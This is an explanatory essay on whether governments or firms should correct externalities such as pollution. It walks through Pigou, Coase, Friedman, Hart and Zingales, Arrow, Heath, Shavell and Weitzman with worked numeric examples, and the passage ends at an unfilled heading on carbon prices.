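# Whether governments or firms should correct large social externalities

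## What is an externality, and what does correcting one mean?

An externality is an effect of an activity on others that does not work through the price system (Laffont, 2018, in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*). For example, factory smoke soils washing and buildings in a nearby town, and nobody compensates the townspeople. Some externalities are benefits, as when a private park improves the air for the whole neighbourhood. When a firm profits from an activity that harms outsiders, economists and lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether governments or the firm should be responsible for correcting the harm.

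The private cost of an activity is what the firm pays for wages, materials, machinery and capital. The social cost is the private cost plus the harm to outsiders. A firm that weighs its revenue against its private cost alone can profit from an activity that leaves people as a whole worse off.

Some losses to other people don't count as externalities. A firm that invents a cheaper way to make a product may ruin rivals who own older machines without compensating them. The economist Arthur Pigou called it a fallacy to treat their loss as a social cost, because customers gain whatever the old producers lose through the lower price. He had in mind some British towns that put off electric lighting until their municipal gas plant had worn out. The harm from smoke does count, because no customer gains what the neighbours lose by breathing it.

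### A factory with two processes

A factory can run either of two processes. The dirty process earns a profit of 100 and does harm of 30 to the people living nearby. The clean process earns 90 and does no harm. A firm that considers only its own profit picks the dirty process. After the harm is subtracted, the dirty process is worth 70 to society and the clean one 90. The firm gains 10 by choosing the dirty process, but its neighbours lose 30, so society as a whole loses 20.

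A government could tax the harm at 30, make the firm liable so that the neighbours can sue and recover 30, or ban the dirty process.

| Rule | Firm's profit, dirty | Firm's profit, clean | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | Dirty |
| Tax of 30 on the harm | 70 | 90 | Clean |
| Liability for the harm of 30 | 70 | 90 | Clean |
| Ban on the dirty process | Not available | 90 | Clean |

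All three rules bring about the clean process here, but they would differ if the firm stayed dirty. A tax would send the firm's 30 to the treasury, while liability would send it to the neighbours. The Dallas Fed draws the same contrast for a railway whose engines start fires in a farmer's fields. Under liability the railway compensates the farmer, and under a tax a third party receives the money. In either case the firm's payment is a transfer, and the loss to society is the harm from the smoke.

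A ban also requires the government to know more than a tax does. Suppose the clean process earned only 60. Switching would then cost the firm 40 and spare the neighbours 30, so society would do better with the dirty process (70 against 60). Under a tax of 30, the firm would stay dirty and keep 70. A ban would force the switch and waste 10. Economists call a tax equal to the external harm of one more unit of an activity a Pigouvian tax. Its main attraction, as David Friedman's *Implications of Coase for Law* helps explain, is that the agency setting it must measure the harm but need not know what prevention costs. The firm knows that cost or can find it out, and makes the comparison itself. Which instrument suits a given harm depends on much that this example leaves out.

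The size of the charge also matters. In the original case, the firm gives up 10 by going clean, so it switches only if it expects to pay more than 10, a third of the neighbours' loss of 30. If the neighbours could expect to recover only 6 in court, the firm would be left with 94 by staying dirty and 90 by going clean, so it would stay dirty.

### Pigou's case for taxes

Pigou set out the general argument in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He wrote of "net products" where a modern economist would refer to costs and benefits. In later editions, he defined the private net product of an investment as what the investor gets from it, and the social net product as what everyone gets in total. Self-interest moves money and labour to where the private net product is highest. This is the best use of them only if the private and social net products are equal, and Pigou thought they often are not.

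Pigou's examples include the factory that spoils a residential district, the motor car that wears out the public road, and the sale of alcohol, which he would charge with the cost of the extra police and prisons that drinking makes necessary. In each case the people who suffer are outside the deal. A landlord and a tenant can rewrite a bad lease, but a distiller and a drinker can't cover the cost of police and prisons by changing the contract between them. So the state has to act, most obviously with taxes on activities that do harm and bounties (subsidies) for those that do uncompensated good. The 1920 edition already adds direct coercion as an occasional third means. Pigou described Britain's petrol duty and motor licence tax, which paid for roads, as a very incomplete application of the principle behind such taxes.

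Pigou trusted governments less than his reputation suggests. He thought a gap between private and social net product created only a "prima facie case" for intervention. The authority also had to be fit to intervene, and he recognised that public bodies can be ignorant, corrupt or swayed by organised groups. Elected bodies tend to look no further than the next election, and their territories often do not match the industry they are supposed to control. He believed that permanent commissions of specially chosen members, with long terms and suitable territories, could overcome most of these defects. He also believed that government in England had become more honest and more capable over the previous century.

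### Coase's reply

The most influential criticism of Pigou's approach came from Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because restraining a factory to spare its neighbours harms the factory and its customers. Economists after Pigou had asked how to restrain the factory, but Coase thought they should ask which harm is more serious.

He then showed that the parties might settle this themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land, where the first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two tons and the third another three. Crops sell at $1 a ton. If the rancher is liable, a third steer adds $3 a year in damages, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 above his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, so he forgoes $3 by keeping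 it. Because the steer costs him the same either way, the herd is the same size under both rules, and the choice of rule affects only who pays whom.

The same reasoning applies to the factory. If it has the right to emit smoke, its neighbours can offer it between 10 and 30 to run the clean process, and both sides gain. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them at least 30 for permission to pollute, which is worth only 10 to it, so it runs the clean process. Coase's result requires that the parties know who holds the right, since otherwise they have nothing to trade, and that bargaining costs nothing.

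He called the second condition very unrealistic. People who want to strike a bargain have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two farmers can manage that. But if the units in the factory example are millions of dollars, and the harm falls equally on three million people, each of them loses $10 a year. A bargain that moves the firm to the clean process would create a gain of $20 million, or a little under $7 for each victim. If finding, organising and representing the victims costs more than $7 a head, the bargain is not worth making. Each victim also does best by letting the others pay, because clean air reaches even those who contributed nothing. Giving the victims the legal right removes that difficulty but can create another. If the dirty process is the better choice, as it was when the clean one earned only 60, the firm would need consent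 from all three million people, and any one of them could hold out. Victims who are not yet born cannot bargain at all.

When bargaining is expensive, the law's first allocation of rights tends to stick, so it matters whether that allocation was a good one. Coase accepted that government regulation could improve on the market in such cases, and thought this particularly likely for a smoke nuisance that affects many people. He also thought that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation in general, and that doing nothing would often cost the least. He asked for a comparison of arrangements that were feasible in practice, including the cost of running each one. Pigou had asked for something close to that when he wrote of a prima facie case. On harms with millions of victims, the two agree more than the usual contrast between them implies.

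A second part of the criticism applies even where bargaining is impractical. In one of Coase's examples, smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device to stop it costs $90 a year, and the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax leads the factory to install the device, so society spends $90 to prevent harm that the residents could have avoided for $40. Full compensation has a similar flaw, because a farmer who receives the market price for every burnt field has no reason to plant elsewhere. The objection is strong where victims can protect themselves cheaply, but much weaker when the harm reaches everyone in a region, or everyone alive, and there is nowhere to move to.

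### How much correction is enough

Correcting an externality usually means reducing the harm until further prevention would cost more than the harm it avoids, rather than eliminating the harm entirely. Coase called this goal "the optimum amount of smoke pollution". Suppose a factory does harm of 30 and can remove it in three equal steps, which cost the firm 2, 6 and 15. The first two steps are worth taking because each avoids 10 of harm for less than 10. The third would spend 15 to avoid 10, so the factory should stop with 10 of harm remaining. Society then bears a total cost of 18 (8 for prevention and 10 of harm), compared with 23 under complete prevention and 30 with no prevention.

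In the example of the two processes, the right amount of harm was zero, but only because spending 10 prevented all 30 of the harm. More often, each further reduction in harm costs more than the last, and removing the final traces of a pollutant can cost more than removing all the rest. People still suffer any harm that remains. A tax compensates them only if the government passes the money on to them, while liability makes the polluter pay them directly.

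This reasoning needs a figure for the harm, and that figure may be hard to defend. The 30 might stand for laundry bills, or for asthma and early deaths. Coase used market values, as economists of his time did, but said people choosing between arrangements should consider their effects on all spheres of life. People who agree on every step of the calculation can still disagree about how much prevention it justifies, because they value the harm differently.

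### Large externalities and limited liability

For the choice between governments and firms, three features make an externality large. The harm may exceed the value of everything the firm owns, so the firm cannot pay for it afterwards. It may cross a border, so that the victims live under a different government from the one with power over the firm. Or it may be irreversible, like a death or the extinction of a species, so that damages cannot restore what was lost. A harm can have one of these features without the others. Each weakens a remedy that worked well for the factory and its neighbours.

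The first feature matters more because most large firms have limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's remaining debts. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of a person who buys $100 of stock and risks only that $100. The corporation's own liability is not limited, so its creditors can take everything it has. But if a firm with assets of 200 does harm of 1,000, its victims can collect at most 200 and must bear the other 800, however rich the shareholders are.

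Limited liability covers debts to people who never chose to deal with the firm, as well as debts to banks that did. The first group includes victims of torts, which are wrongs for which the victim can claim damages. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* says the rule has prevailed in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century. According to the paper, scholars generally agree that the rule encourages excessive risk-taking, because it lets corporations avoid the full costs of what they do, but conventionally accept this in exchange for raising capital efficiently. *Against Limited Liability* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues for a federal statute that would place liability on the people who control a corporation.

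There are two broad positions on who should correct large external harms. The first, familiar from the economist Milton Friedman, is that firms should obey the law and seek profit, while governments tax the harm, forbid it or make firms liable for it. On this view, the factory may run its dirty process until a public rule makes the clean one more profitable. The second is that governments are often too slow, too close to industry or too confined by their borders to correct these harms alone, so firms must correct some of the harm themselves. On the second view, the factory should sometimes give up the 10 even though no law requires it to.

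## Why might firms be asked only to obey the law and seek profit?

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman 1970), an essay in the New York Times Magazine, made the best-known case for leaving external harm to governments. People tend to remember it for its claim that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Friedman reached that claim through several separate arguments, some about who has the right to decide and others about what an executive can achieve.

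### Friedman's argument

Friedman argues that only people can have responsibilities, so any claim about what "business" owes society must really be about executives. A corporate executive is an employee of the owners, and his duty is to run the company as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the rules of the society. Friedman allows for exceptions. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, its manager should aim at good care or good teaching instead. A man who owns his business outright may spend his own money as he likes. An executive may also follow his conscience by giving away his salary or refusing to work for certain companies, but not by spending the owners' money.

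Friedman gives the example of an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. In the earlier factory example, the dirty process earned 100 and did harm of 30, while the clean process earned 90. A manager who picks the clean process on his own initiative costs the shareholders 10. If he recovers the 10 by raising prices or cutting wages, the customers or workers pay it instead. Friedman calls this a tax, because the manager decides who pays, how much, and for what purpose. A legislature that did the same would answer to voters, and courts would check it. The manager was chosen only by the shareholders, to serve their interests, so Friedman argues that if executives are to act as civil servants, a political process should select them.

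The neighbours could make the same complaint about the dirty process. It costs them 30, and they did not choose the manager either. Friedman could answer that the law defines what the neighbours are entitled to, and that a firm that obeys the law takes nothing that belongs to them. His argument therefore depends on the law having defined those entitlements roughly correctly.

Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend the money well. In his example, a company that holds down its prices to help fight inflation may only leave its customers with more to spend elsewhere, or cause shortages by producing less. An executive is presumably an expert in making and selling his product, but he wasn't chosen for his knowledge of inflation. The factory manager may also lack the expertise to judge whether the smoke causes asthma, or how much of the town's bad air he should pay to clean up when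 a dozen other factories contribute to it.

Even a manager who knew what to do might be unable to keep doing it. Shareholders may dismiss him, as may new owners if his policy pushes down the share price. Customers and workers can leave for companies with fewer scruples. *The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by the historian David Chan Smith (2024), describes letters in which Friedman regretted not spelling out how this argument depends on competition. Friedman wrote that under vigorous competition, a company that spends money without getting it back will tend to make losses and close, so only a firm with monopoly profits can keep up the spending. His test was whether the company could reasonably expect a dollar of profit, over the long run if necessary, for each dollar of cost. A clean process that pays for itself by attracting better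 workers would pass, though Friedman thought it hypocritical to call it social responsibility.

This part of the argument is a prediction, and someone who rejects the rest of the essay could still accept it. If Friedman is right, firms with strong competitors will seldom restrain themselves for long.

Milton Friedman expected readers to object that problems such as pollution are too urgent to wait for politics. He said he shared Adam Smith's scepticism about people who claim to trade for the public good, but his main answer was about principle. He argued that those who want firms to act first have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and are trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. He accepted that a free society makes it hard for good people to do good, but he thought this a small drawback compared with the benefit of making it hard for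 evil people to do evil.

That answer fits when a legislature has considered a tax on smoke and voted it down. It fits less well when the legislature has not yet taken up the question, or when the victims live in another country and have no vote, because the victims have not been outvoted in either case.

Friedman also states the limit on profit-seeking twice, in different terms. Near the beginning, he says the executive must respect the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". At the end, he quotes his own book *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which says business must stay within "the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition "without deception or fraud". If the law permits the factory's smoke but nearly everyone in the town and the trade thinks a decent firm would not emit it, the first wording might forbid the dirty process,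 while the second allows it as long as the firm deceives nobody. Friedman never says what ethical custom contains, and a generous reading of the phrase would include much of the view he was attacking. Smith quotes him in 1965 saying that markets need some commonly accepted set of moral values, a subject on which Friedman thought people were largely ignorant.

### When profit-seeking is enough

Economists usually defend profit-seeking by its results. Jones and Felps (2013), in *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, report that supporters of maximizing shareholder wealth argue that it maximizes social welfare, although Jones and Felps think the goal suited an earlier era better than the present one. Friedman also defended profit-seeking by its results, telling a correspondent that a corporation contributed most to the public interest by maximizing profits.

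With the earlier tax of 30 on the factory's smoke, each process earns the firm exactly what it is worth to society. A manager who compares the two profits therefore also compares the two social values, even if he knows nothing about smoke and cares nothing for the neighbours. This removes Friedman's problem of expertise, because the manager needs to know only his own costs and the tax. The economists Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), give a general version. If markets are complete and competitive, and every firm compensates each person it harms, a rise in a firm's value after those payments makes its shareholders better off and nobody worse off. All shareholders, including those who care about other people, would then favour maximizing value.

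This division of labor, in which governments set rules and prices for harm and firms seek profit within them, depends on five conditions:

- The government knows how large the harm is. If it puts the smoke damage at 8 when the true figure is 30, the dirty process still earns 92 after tax and the firm keeps using it.
- The price arrives in time. If the factory's figures are yearly and the tax comes five years late, the firm has gained an extra 50 and the neighbours have lost 150. No later tax can reverse a death.
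- The government or the victims can collect. A firm that would go bankrupt before it had paid for all the harm does not face the full price.
- The harm is within the regulator's reach. A government has little power over a foreign factory whose smoke drifts across the border, and a tax at home may persuade a domestic factory to move there.
- Firms do not steer the process. The tax would cut the factory's profit from 100 to 90, so the firm gains from any lobbying campaign that defeats the tax for less than 10.

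The conditions need not hold perfectly. A tax of 15, only half the harm, would still make the factory switch to the clean process. The division of labor fails when the errors bring the expected charge below the cost of prevention, which is more likely when prevention is expensive.

The fifth condition is awkward for Friedman, who thought that industries often take over the agencies meant to regulate them. Yet he did not ask firms to hold back. Smith quotes him as having "no complaint" about businesses that do this, since the public had been foolish enough to give them the means. Smith also disputes the common reading of Friedman as a believer in a moral division of labor between firms and the state. In Smith's account, Friedman was concerned with two ways of making decisions, through prices and through politics, and wanted to keep politics out of companies and reduce its control over markets.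 Reducing that control would leave firms with fewer agencies to capture, but it would do little about a harm that continues until some public body acts.

### Profit and damage that cannot be separated

Suppose some of the factory's shareholders care about the neighbours. Friedman would let the company earn the full 100 and let those shareholders spend their dividends on good causes. This works for charity, because a shareholder who wants to support an environmental group can write a cheque as easily as the company can.

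Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, object that charity is a special case. Often the same decision creates both the profit and the damage, and individuals cannot cheaply undo the damage. In one of their examples, shareholders who worry about mass killings could donate Walmart's profit from high-capacity ammunition magazines to gun-control campaigns, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. In the factory example, the dirty process brings the shareholders an extra 10, which would pay for repairing the damage only if they could remove 30 of harm from the air for 10 or less.

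Their model describes how a shareholder would vote if the company asked. The shareholder gives the damage a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 means that he cares only about money, and a weight of 1 means that a dollar of harm to a stranger counts as much as a dollar of lost profit. He votes for the clean process if

profit when clean > profit when dirty − λ × damage.

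For the factory, the condition is 90 > 100 − 30λ, so a shareholder prefers the clean process if his weight λ is more than one third. If shareholders with weights above one third hold most of the votes, the company chooses the clean process without any law requiring it.

The threshold depends on how much of the damage a small shareholder feels responsible for. In the 2017 model, a person with 1% of the shares counts only 1% of the damage. In their 2022 article, Hart and Zingales let each shareholder weigh his own loss against the whole effect on everyone else, including the other shareholders. Someone with 1% of the factory loses 0.1 if it goes clean. The neighbours gain 30 and the other shareholders lose 9.9, so everyone else together gains 20.1. He votes for the clean process if his weight on others is above 0.1 divided by 20.1, or about half of one percent. For someone with a third of the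 shares, the threshold is one seventh. So when ownership is widely spread, almost any concern for others is enough. Because the two versions give such different answers, predicting how real shareholders would vote requires evidence on how they think about their share of the blame.

Friedman's conclusion still holds in the 2017 model if shareholders care too little, which for the factory means that most votes belong to people with weights below one third. It also holds if the government has already priced the harm, since a tax of 30 makes the clean process more profitable. A third case is when going clean costs as much as the harm it prevents. If the clean process earned only 70, the firm would give up 30 to spare the neighbours 30, which amounts to a gift, and anyone with a weight below 1 would vote against it. Hart and Zingales treat charitable giving as a case of this kind. They also concede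 that if shareholders' moral views differ enough, maximizing market value might be the best workable goal, because voting may combine such views badly.

The model also gives a reason to take Friedman's warning about dismissal seriously. Suppose the shareholders have chosen the clean process, so the company is worth 90. A bidder who cares only about money offers 95 and announces that anyone who refuses will receive 92 after the takeover. Each small shareholder knows that his decision will hardly affect the result. He does better by selling whether the bid succeeds or fails, so he sells even if he would have voted against the dirty process. The bidder then switches to the dirty process, which raises the company's value to 100, and gains 5. Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company for 100 and make it clean, which would reduce its value to 90. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral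 drift". American court decisions and takeover defences have since made such bids very difficult, but Hart and Zingales think some drift remains wherever boards and fund managers believe that the law requires them to maximize value.

They leave a related problem open. A firm that switches to a clean process may lose the whole market to a rival that uses a cheaper, dirty one. Its shareholders then give up their profit and the damage happens anyway.

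The democratic reply is that a shareholder vote is a poor substitute for an election. Shareholders get votes in proportion to their shares, so a rich investor abroad may have thousands, while people who breathe the company's smoke may have none. Friedman had already rejected this kind of pressure from shareholders. When his essay appeared, campaigners associated with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had bought twelve General Motors shares and were asking for three new directors to represent the public. Friedman said that such shareholders were trying to make other shareholders, or customers and employees, pay for causes they had not chosen. Hart and Zingales answer that no choice is neutral. If the majority votes for cleaner production, the other shareholders lose money, but if the company keeps polluting, shareholders who object to the pollution are worse off.

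Hart and Zingales's answer is persuasive for smoke, which nobody wants for its own sake, but less so when people disagree about whether an activity does harm. In one of their examples, anti-abortion shareholders want a distributor of abortion pills to sell fewer of them. A shareholder vote could then restrict a lawful product that most citizens wanted to keep available, and Friedman's remark that one man's good is another's evil applies directly.

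### Arrow's case for ethical codes

A vote also does little if shareholders do not know about the harm. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed unequal knowledge in a 1973 article, *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency*. He accepted much of the case for profit but identified two situations in which maximizing it is inefficient. In the first, a firm does not pay for a cost it creates, such as pollution. In the second, the seller knows much more than the buyer about the product, particularly its safety.

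Suppose a safer version of a machine costs 10 more to make, and buyers would value the added safety at 25 if they could recognize it. They can't, and they won't pay extra on a manufacturer's word, so an honest manufacturer would spend 10 and get nothing back. Manufacturers therefore sell the less safe version, and buyers and sellers together miss a gain of 15. They could share that gain if every manufacturer followed a code requiring the safer version and buyers trusted the code. But each manufacturer could still save 10 by cheating, so the trade would have to enforce the code. A summary of Arrow's article that Oxford University Press publishes with a business-ethics textbook compares such codes to those of doctors and lawyers, which their professions teach strenuously and enforce strictly.

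Similar reasoning applies to people who never buy anything from the firm. A chemical company may know from its own tests that a discharge is toxic years before the families downstream do. Until the harm is discovered, the families cannot sue over it and regulators cannot tax it. A code that obliges firms to act on what they know could protect people in the meantime. However, firms have less self-interested reason to follow such a code than a product-safety code, because the families are not customers and cannot reward the firm for its honesty.

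Arrow weighed codes against regulation, taxes and legal liability, but did not propose them as a replacement for law. The textbook summary reports that he thought some regulation was necessary for Friedman's argument to work. In *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, Cato and Lutz (2018) find that throughout his work Arrow regarded moral obligations and social norms as important for overcoming market failures, and thought that norms and public policy influence each other.

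A democratic critic would object to manufacturers writing the code, because they would then decide how much risk other people should accept, and they may also use the code to keep out cheaper competitors. Adam Smith warned that meetings between people in the same trade tend to end in a conspiracy against the public or a scheme to raise prices. The critic would prefer a statute that makes firms disclose what they know and leaves the acceptable level of risk to an elected body. The critic seems right about who should set the level of risk. But a disclosure law is hard to enforce when only the firm knows what it has left out, so it still relies on some honesty inside the firm. Even Friedman's narrower limit forbids a company to lie about its test results, though it is less clear whether it forbids keeping quiet about a danger that nobody has asked about.

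### Heath's market-failures approach

Most philosophers who write about business ethics are inclined to reject profit maximization as a principle, according to *Utilitarianism and Business Ethics*. The philosopher Joseph Heath keeps much of it. In essays collected in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society allows firms to pursue profit because competition between them tends to produce efficient results. Market failures, such as externalities or defects that buyers cannot see, are situations in which competition does not produce those results. The reason for allowing firms to pursue profit is then missing, so Heath concludes that a firm should not make its money from a market failure, even if the law allows it.

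Heath's view extends Friedman's ban on deception and fraud. Fraud is wrong in a market partly because a misled customer may pay more for a product than it is worth to him, which makes people worse off overall. Pollution can also make people worse off overall, so anyone who accepts the ban on fraud for this reason needs to explain why it shouldn't extend to pollution. Heath's list of firms' duties includes minimizing negative externalities, reducing the gap between what the firm and its customers know, and not opposing regulation that would correct a market failure.

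For the factory, the duty would rule out the dirty process, which earns the firm an extra 10 but does 30 of harm to its neighbours. Because the standard is efficiency, the duty would presumably allow the dirty process if the clean one earned only 60. The duty does not depend on what shareholders want, so it would apply even to a company whose owners all had a weight of zero in Hart and Zingales's model. It is also narrower than a general duty to do good, since the manager need not fight poverty or improve the schools. This narrows Friedman's question about how an executive could know what society needs, though the manager must still estimate the harm his own firm does.

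The democratic reply is that the estimate of 30 may include a judgment about how much an asthma attack matters, and people disagree about such judgments. A legislature may have heard the evidence and allowed the smoke to protect jobs in the town. If a manager then closes the dirty process, he replaces the legislature's valuation with his own, and the workers who lose their jobs cannot vote him out.

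Heath's defenders can respond that a legislature which permits the smoke does not require anyone to emit it. Laws are blunt and costly to enforce, so a state leaves many things legal without approving of them. But if the legislature considered the harm and accepted it, the democratic reply gives a manager good reason to hesitate before imposing the cost of reducing the smoke on other people. If it never considered the harm, or could not write a workable rule, the manager is not overriding a public decision.

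This objection largely doesn't apply to Heath's proposed duty for firms not to oppose corrective regulation. A factory that stops lobbying against a smoke tax leaves the legislature to decide how much its neighbours' health is worth, as Friedman wanted.

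## When should government use a tax, liability or a safety rule?

A legislature that decides to act on the factory's smoke still has to choose how. In the earlier example, a tax, liability and a ban all led the firm to the clean process, because everyone knew the harm was 30 and the firm was certain to pay for it. Governments rarely know that much. The instruments also take effect at different times, and governments need different information to use each one.

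A tax applies while an activity goes on, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet, so the government has to estimate the expected harm. This is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a tanker voyage has a 1% chance of a spill that would do $10 million of damage, the right tax on the voyage is the expected harm of $100,000.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court needs to establish only what harm the firm caused. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the court must also determine how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been. According to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using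 explosives.

Unlike strict liability, a negligence rule can lead to too much risky activity because careful firms don't pay for the harm they still cause. Suppose proper precautions on a tanker cost $30,000 a voyage and still leave $20,000 of expected spill damage. A careful owner owes nothing for spills, so he will make any voyage that earns more than $30,000 before the cost of precautions. A voyage that earns $40,000 is profitable for him but costs society $50,000. Under strict liability he would also pay for the spills, so he would not make that voyage.

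Safety rules, such as standards, licences, tests and audits, apply before harm occurs. To write a good rule, the regulator has to understand the risk and the cost of reducing it. It usually cannot study every firm separately, so it often applies the same rule to firms whose risks differ.

### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares liability with regulation on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives examples of all four.

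Liability works well when the person who creates a risk understands it better than an official could. A man cutting down a tree in his backyard can see how close it stands to his neighbour's garage, and no agency could write a sensible rule for that tree. The person creating the risk has little or no such advantage when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with a truck carrying explosives through a tunnel, or when an agency can easily learn the right precaution, as with pasteurizing milk. For some health and environmental risks, an agency with its own medical experts may know more than the firm. A firm that underestimates its risk takes too little care even if it is certain to pay for any damage, and a rule can correct that mistake.

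Liability also works only if the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay all the damages a court could award against it. A safety rule avoids this problem because the firm has to take the required precautions before it may operate.

Even a rich firm will take too little care if it expects not to be sued. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether his workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it. Some harms appear only after many years, and others are spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Courts could respond by raising damages. If only one polluter in four has to pay, charging that one four times the harm would make the expected payment equal to the harm. But larger damages are more likely to exceed what the firm owns.

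The last consideration, administrative cost, favours liability most for harms that good precautions make rare. If a precaution prevents every accident, no one sues, but a regulator must still pay inspectors to check that firms are taking it. When accidents do happen, lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

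Shavell suggests that existing law roughly follows this pattern. It leaves ordinary accidents between neighbours or strangers mostly to liability, while governments regulate hazards such as asbestos and nuclear power. He is tentative about this because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

### Why the two often work best together

Shavell's model also shows when a government should use both liability and a safety rule. In his example, each firm knows how much damage an accident would do, from $10,000 to $100,000, but the regulator knows only that firms are spread evenly over this range. Each extra dollar spent on care reduces the chance of an accident by about a tenth. Ideally, the least dangerous firm would spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so if it relies on a rule alone, it should make every firm spend $86.12, the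 right amount for a firm with average potential damage. Safer firms then spend too much and more dangerous firms too little.

Under liability alone, each firm adjusts its spending to its own risk, but it spends too little if it might escape suit or be unable to pay. Shavell compares three cases:

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better instrument if used alone | Best required spending if firms are also liable |
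|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

When the chance of a lawsuit is 90% or 65%, combining liability with a safety rule works better than using either alone. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the required minimum, so the regulator can lower that minimum and save the safest firms some unnecessary spending. When the chance is 50% and firms have only $60,000, liability alone would not lead any firm to spend more than about $80. Every firm does exactly what the rule requires, and liability adds nothing. If every victim sued and every firm could pay, the rule would be unnecessary.

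Shavell notes that meeting a regulatory standard generally does not protect a firm from liability in practice, and his model favours this arrangement. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes remove liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment may stop a firm from entering a market or trying something new. Society loses if the firm's activity would have benefited other people more than the firm itself. The argument is strongest for products like vaccines, which protect even people who never buy them. It is weaker for activities that mainly harm outsiders, because firms already do too much of them.

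Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, similarly compares liability with taxes. If a tanker owner paid a tax on each barrel of oil carried, strengthening the hull or hiring a pilot boat to guide the ship into port would not lower the tax. Under liability, both precautions save the owner money, and the state need only measure the damage from spills that happen. When pollution enters the air or a large body of water, a tonne of pollutant may do much the same harm whoever releases it, and victims struggle to prove whose pollution hurt them. Shavell conjectures that a tax may work better in these cases, and liability for most other external harms.

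The state can combine liability with a tax. In one version of Shavell's model, the firm should be fully liable when victims sue, and the tax should cover the expected harm when they do not. If expected harm is $100,000 a voyage and victims sue 70% of the time, the tax should be $30,000 a voyage.

### A price or a cap

The earlier argument for a Pigouvian tax, that the government needs to measure the harm but not the cost of prevention, holds if each tonne of pollution does the same harm. If the harm per tonne depends on how much firms emit, the government also needs to predict how firms will respond to the tax, which depends on their prevention costs. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines whether a government unsure of those costs should set a price on pollution or fix its quantity.

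Suppose factories discharge 100 tonnes of waste a year into a lake. The lake can safely absorb 60 tonnes, but each tonne beyond that does $1,000 of damage. The cost of removing one more tonne rises steadily from zero, reaching $40 after 40 tonnes if cleaning is cheap or $80 if it is expensive. The government considers the two cases equally likely. It can cap the discharge at 60 tonnes or tax each tonne discharged, in which case the factories clean up until removing another tonne would cost more than the tax. The table gives the total cost to society, including any damage to the lake.

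| Policy | If cleaning is cheap | If cleaning is expensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 tonnes | $800 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Tax of $60 a tonne | $1,800 | $10,900 | $6,350 |
| Tax of $80 a tonne | $3,200 | $1,600 | $2,400 |

If the government sets a tax of $60, between the two possible costs, and cleaning is expensive, the factories remove only 30 tonnes, and the 10 tonnes above the safe level do $10,000 of damage. A tax of $80 protects the lake in both cases, but if cleaning is cheap, the factories remove 80 tonnes when 40 would have been enough. The cap also protects the lake in both cases, without the unnecessary cleaning.

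The tax becomes the better choice if every tonne does the same harm, say $60, with no safe level. Under the best cap, which is again 60 tonnes, cleaning and damage together cost society $4,800 on average. A tax of $60 a tonne lowers that average to $4,650, because the factories clean more when cleaning is cheap and less when it is expensive. The tax therefore saves $150, whereas with a threshold even the best tax cost $1,200 more than the cap.

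Weitzman derived a general formula for small errors about cost. Let *b* be how quickly the harm from one more tonne rises as emissions rise, *c* how quickly the cost of removing one more tonne rises as firms clean up, and σ² the variance of the government's error about that cost. Then

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²).

A cap is better if *b* is larger than *c*. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, where a little more pollution matters a great deal. Uncertainty about the harm is not in the formula because it affects both policies equally, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about cost. Weitzman also thought a price could be disastrous more often than a cap, so a cautious government that knows little about either curve has a reason to prefer the cap.

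The case for a price is stronger when there are many independent polluters, because a single price leads the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply to make most of the cuts. A government that caps total pollution can keep much of this advantage by issuing permits that add up to the cap and letting firms trade them, a system called cap-and-trade or emissions trading.

### Evidence from carbon prices and clean-air rules

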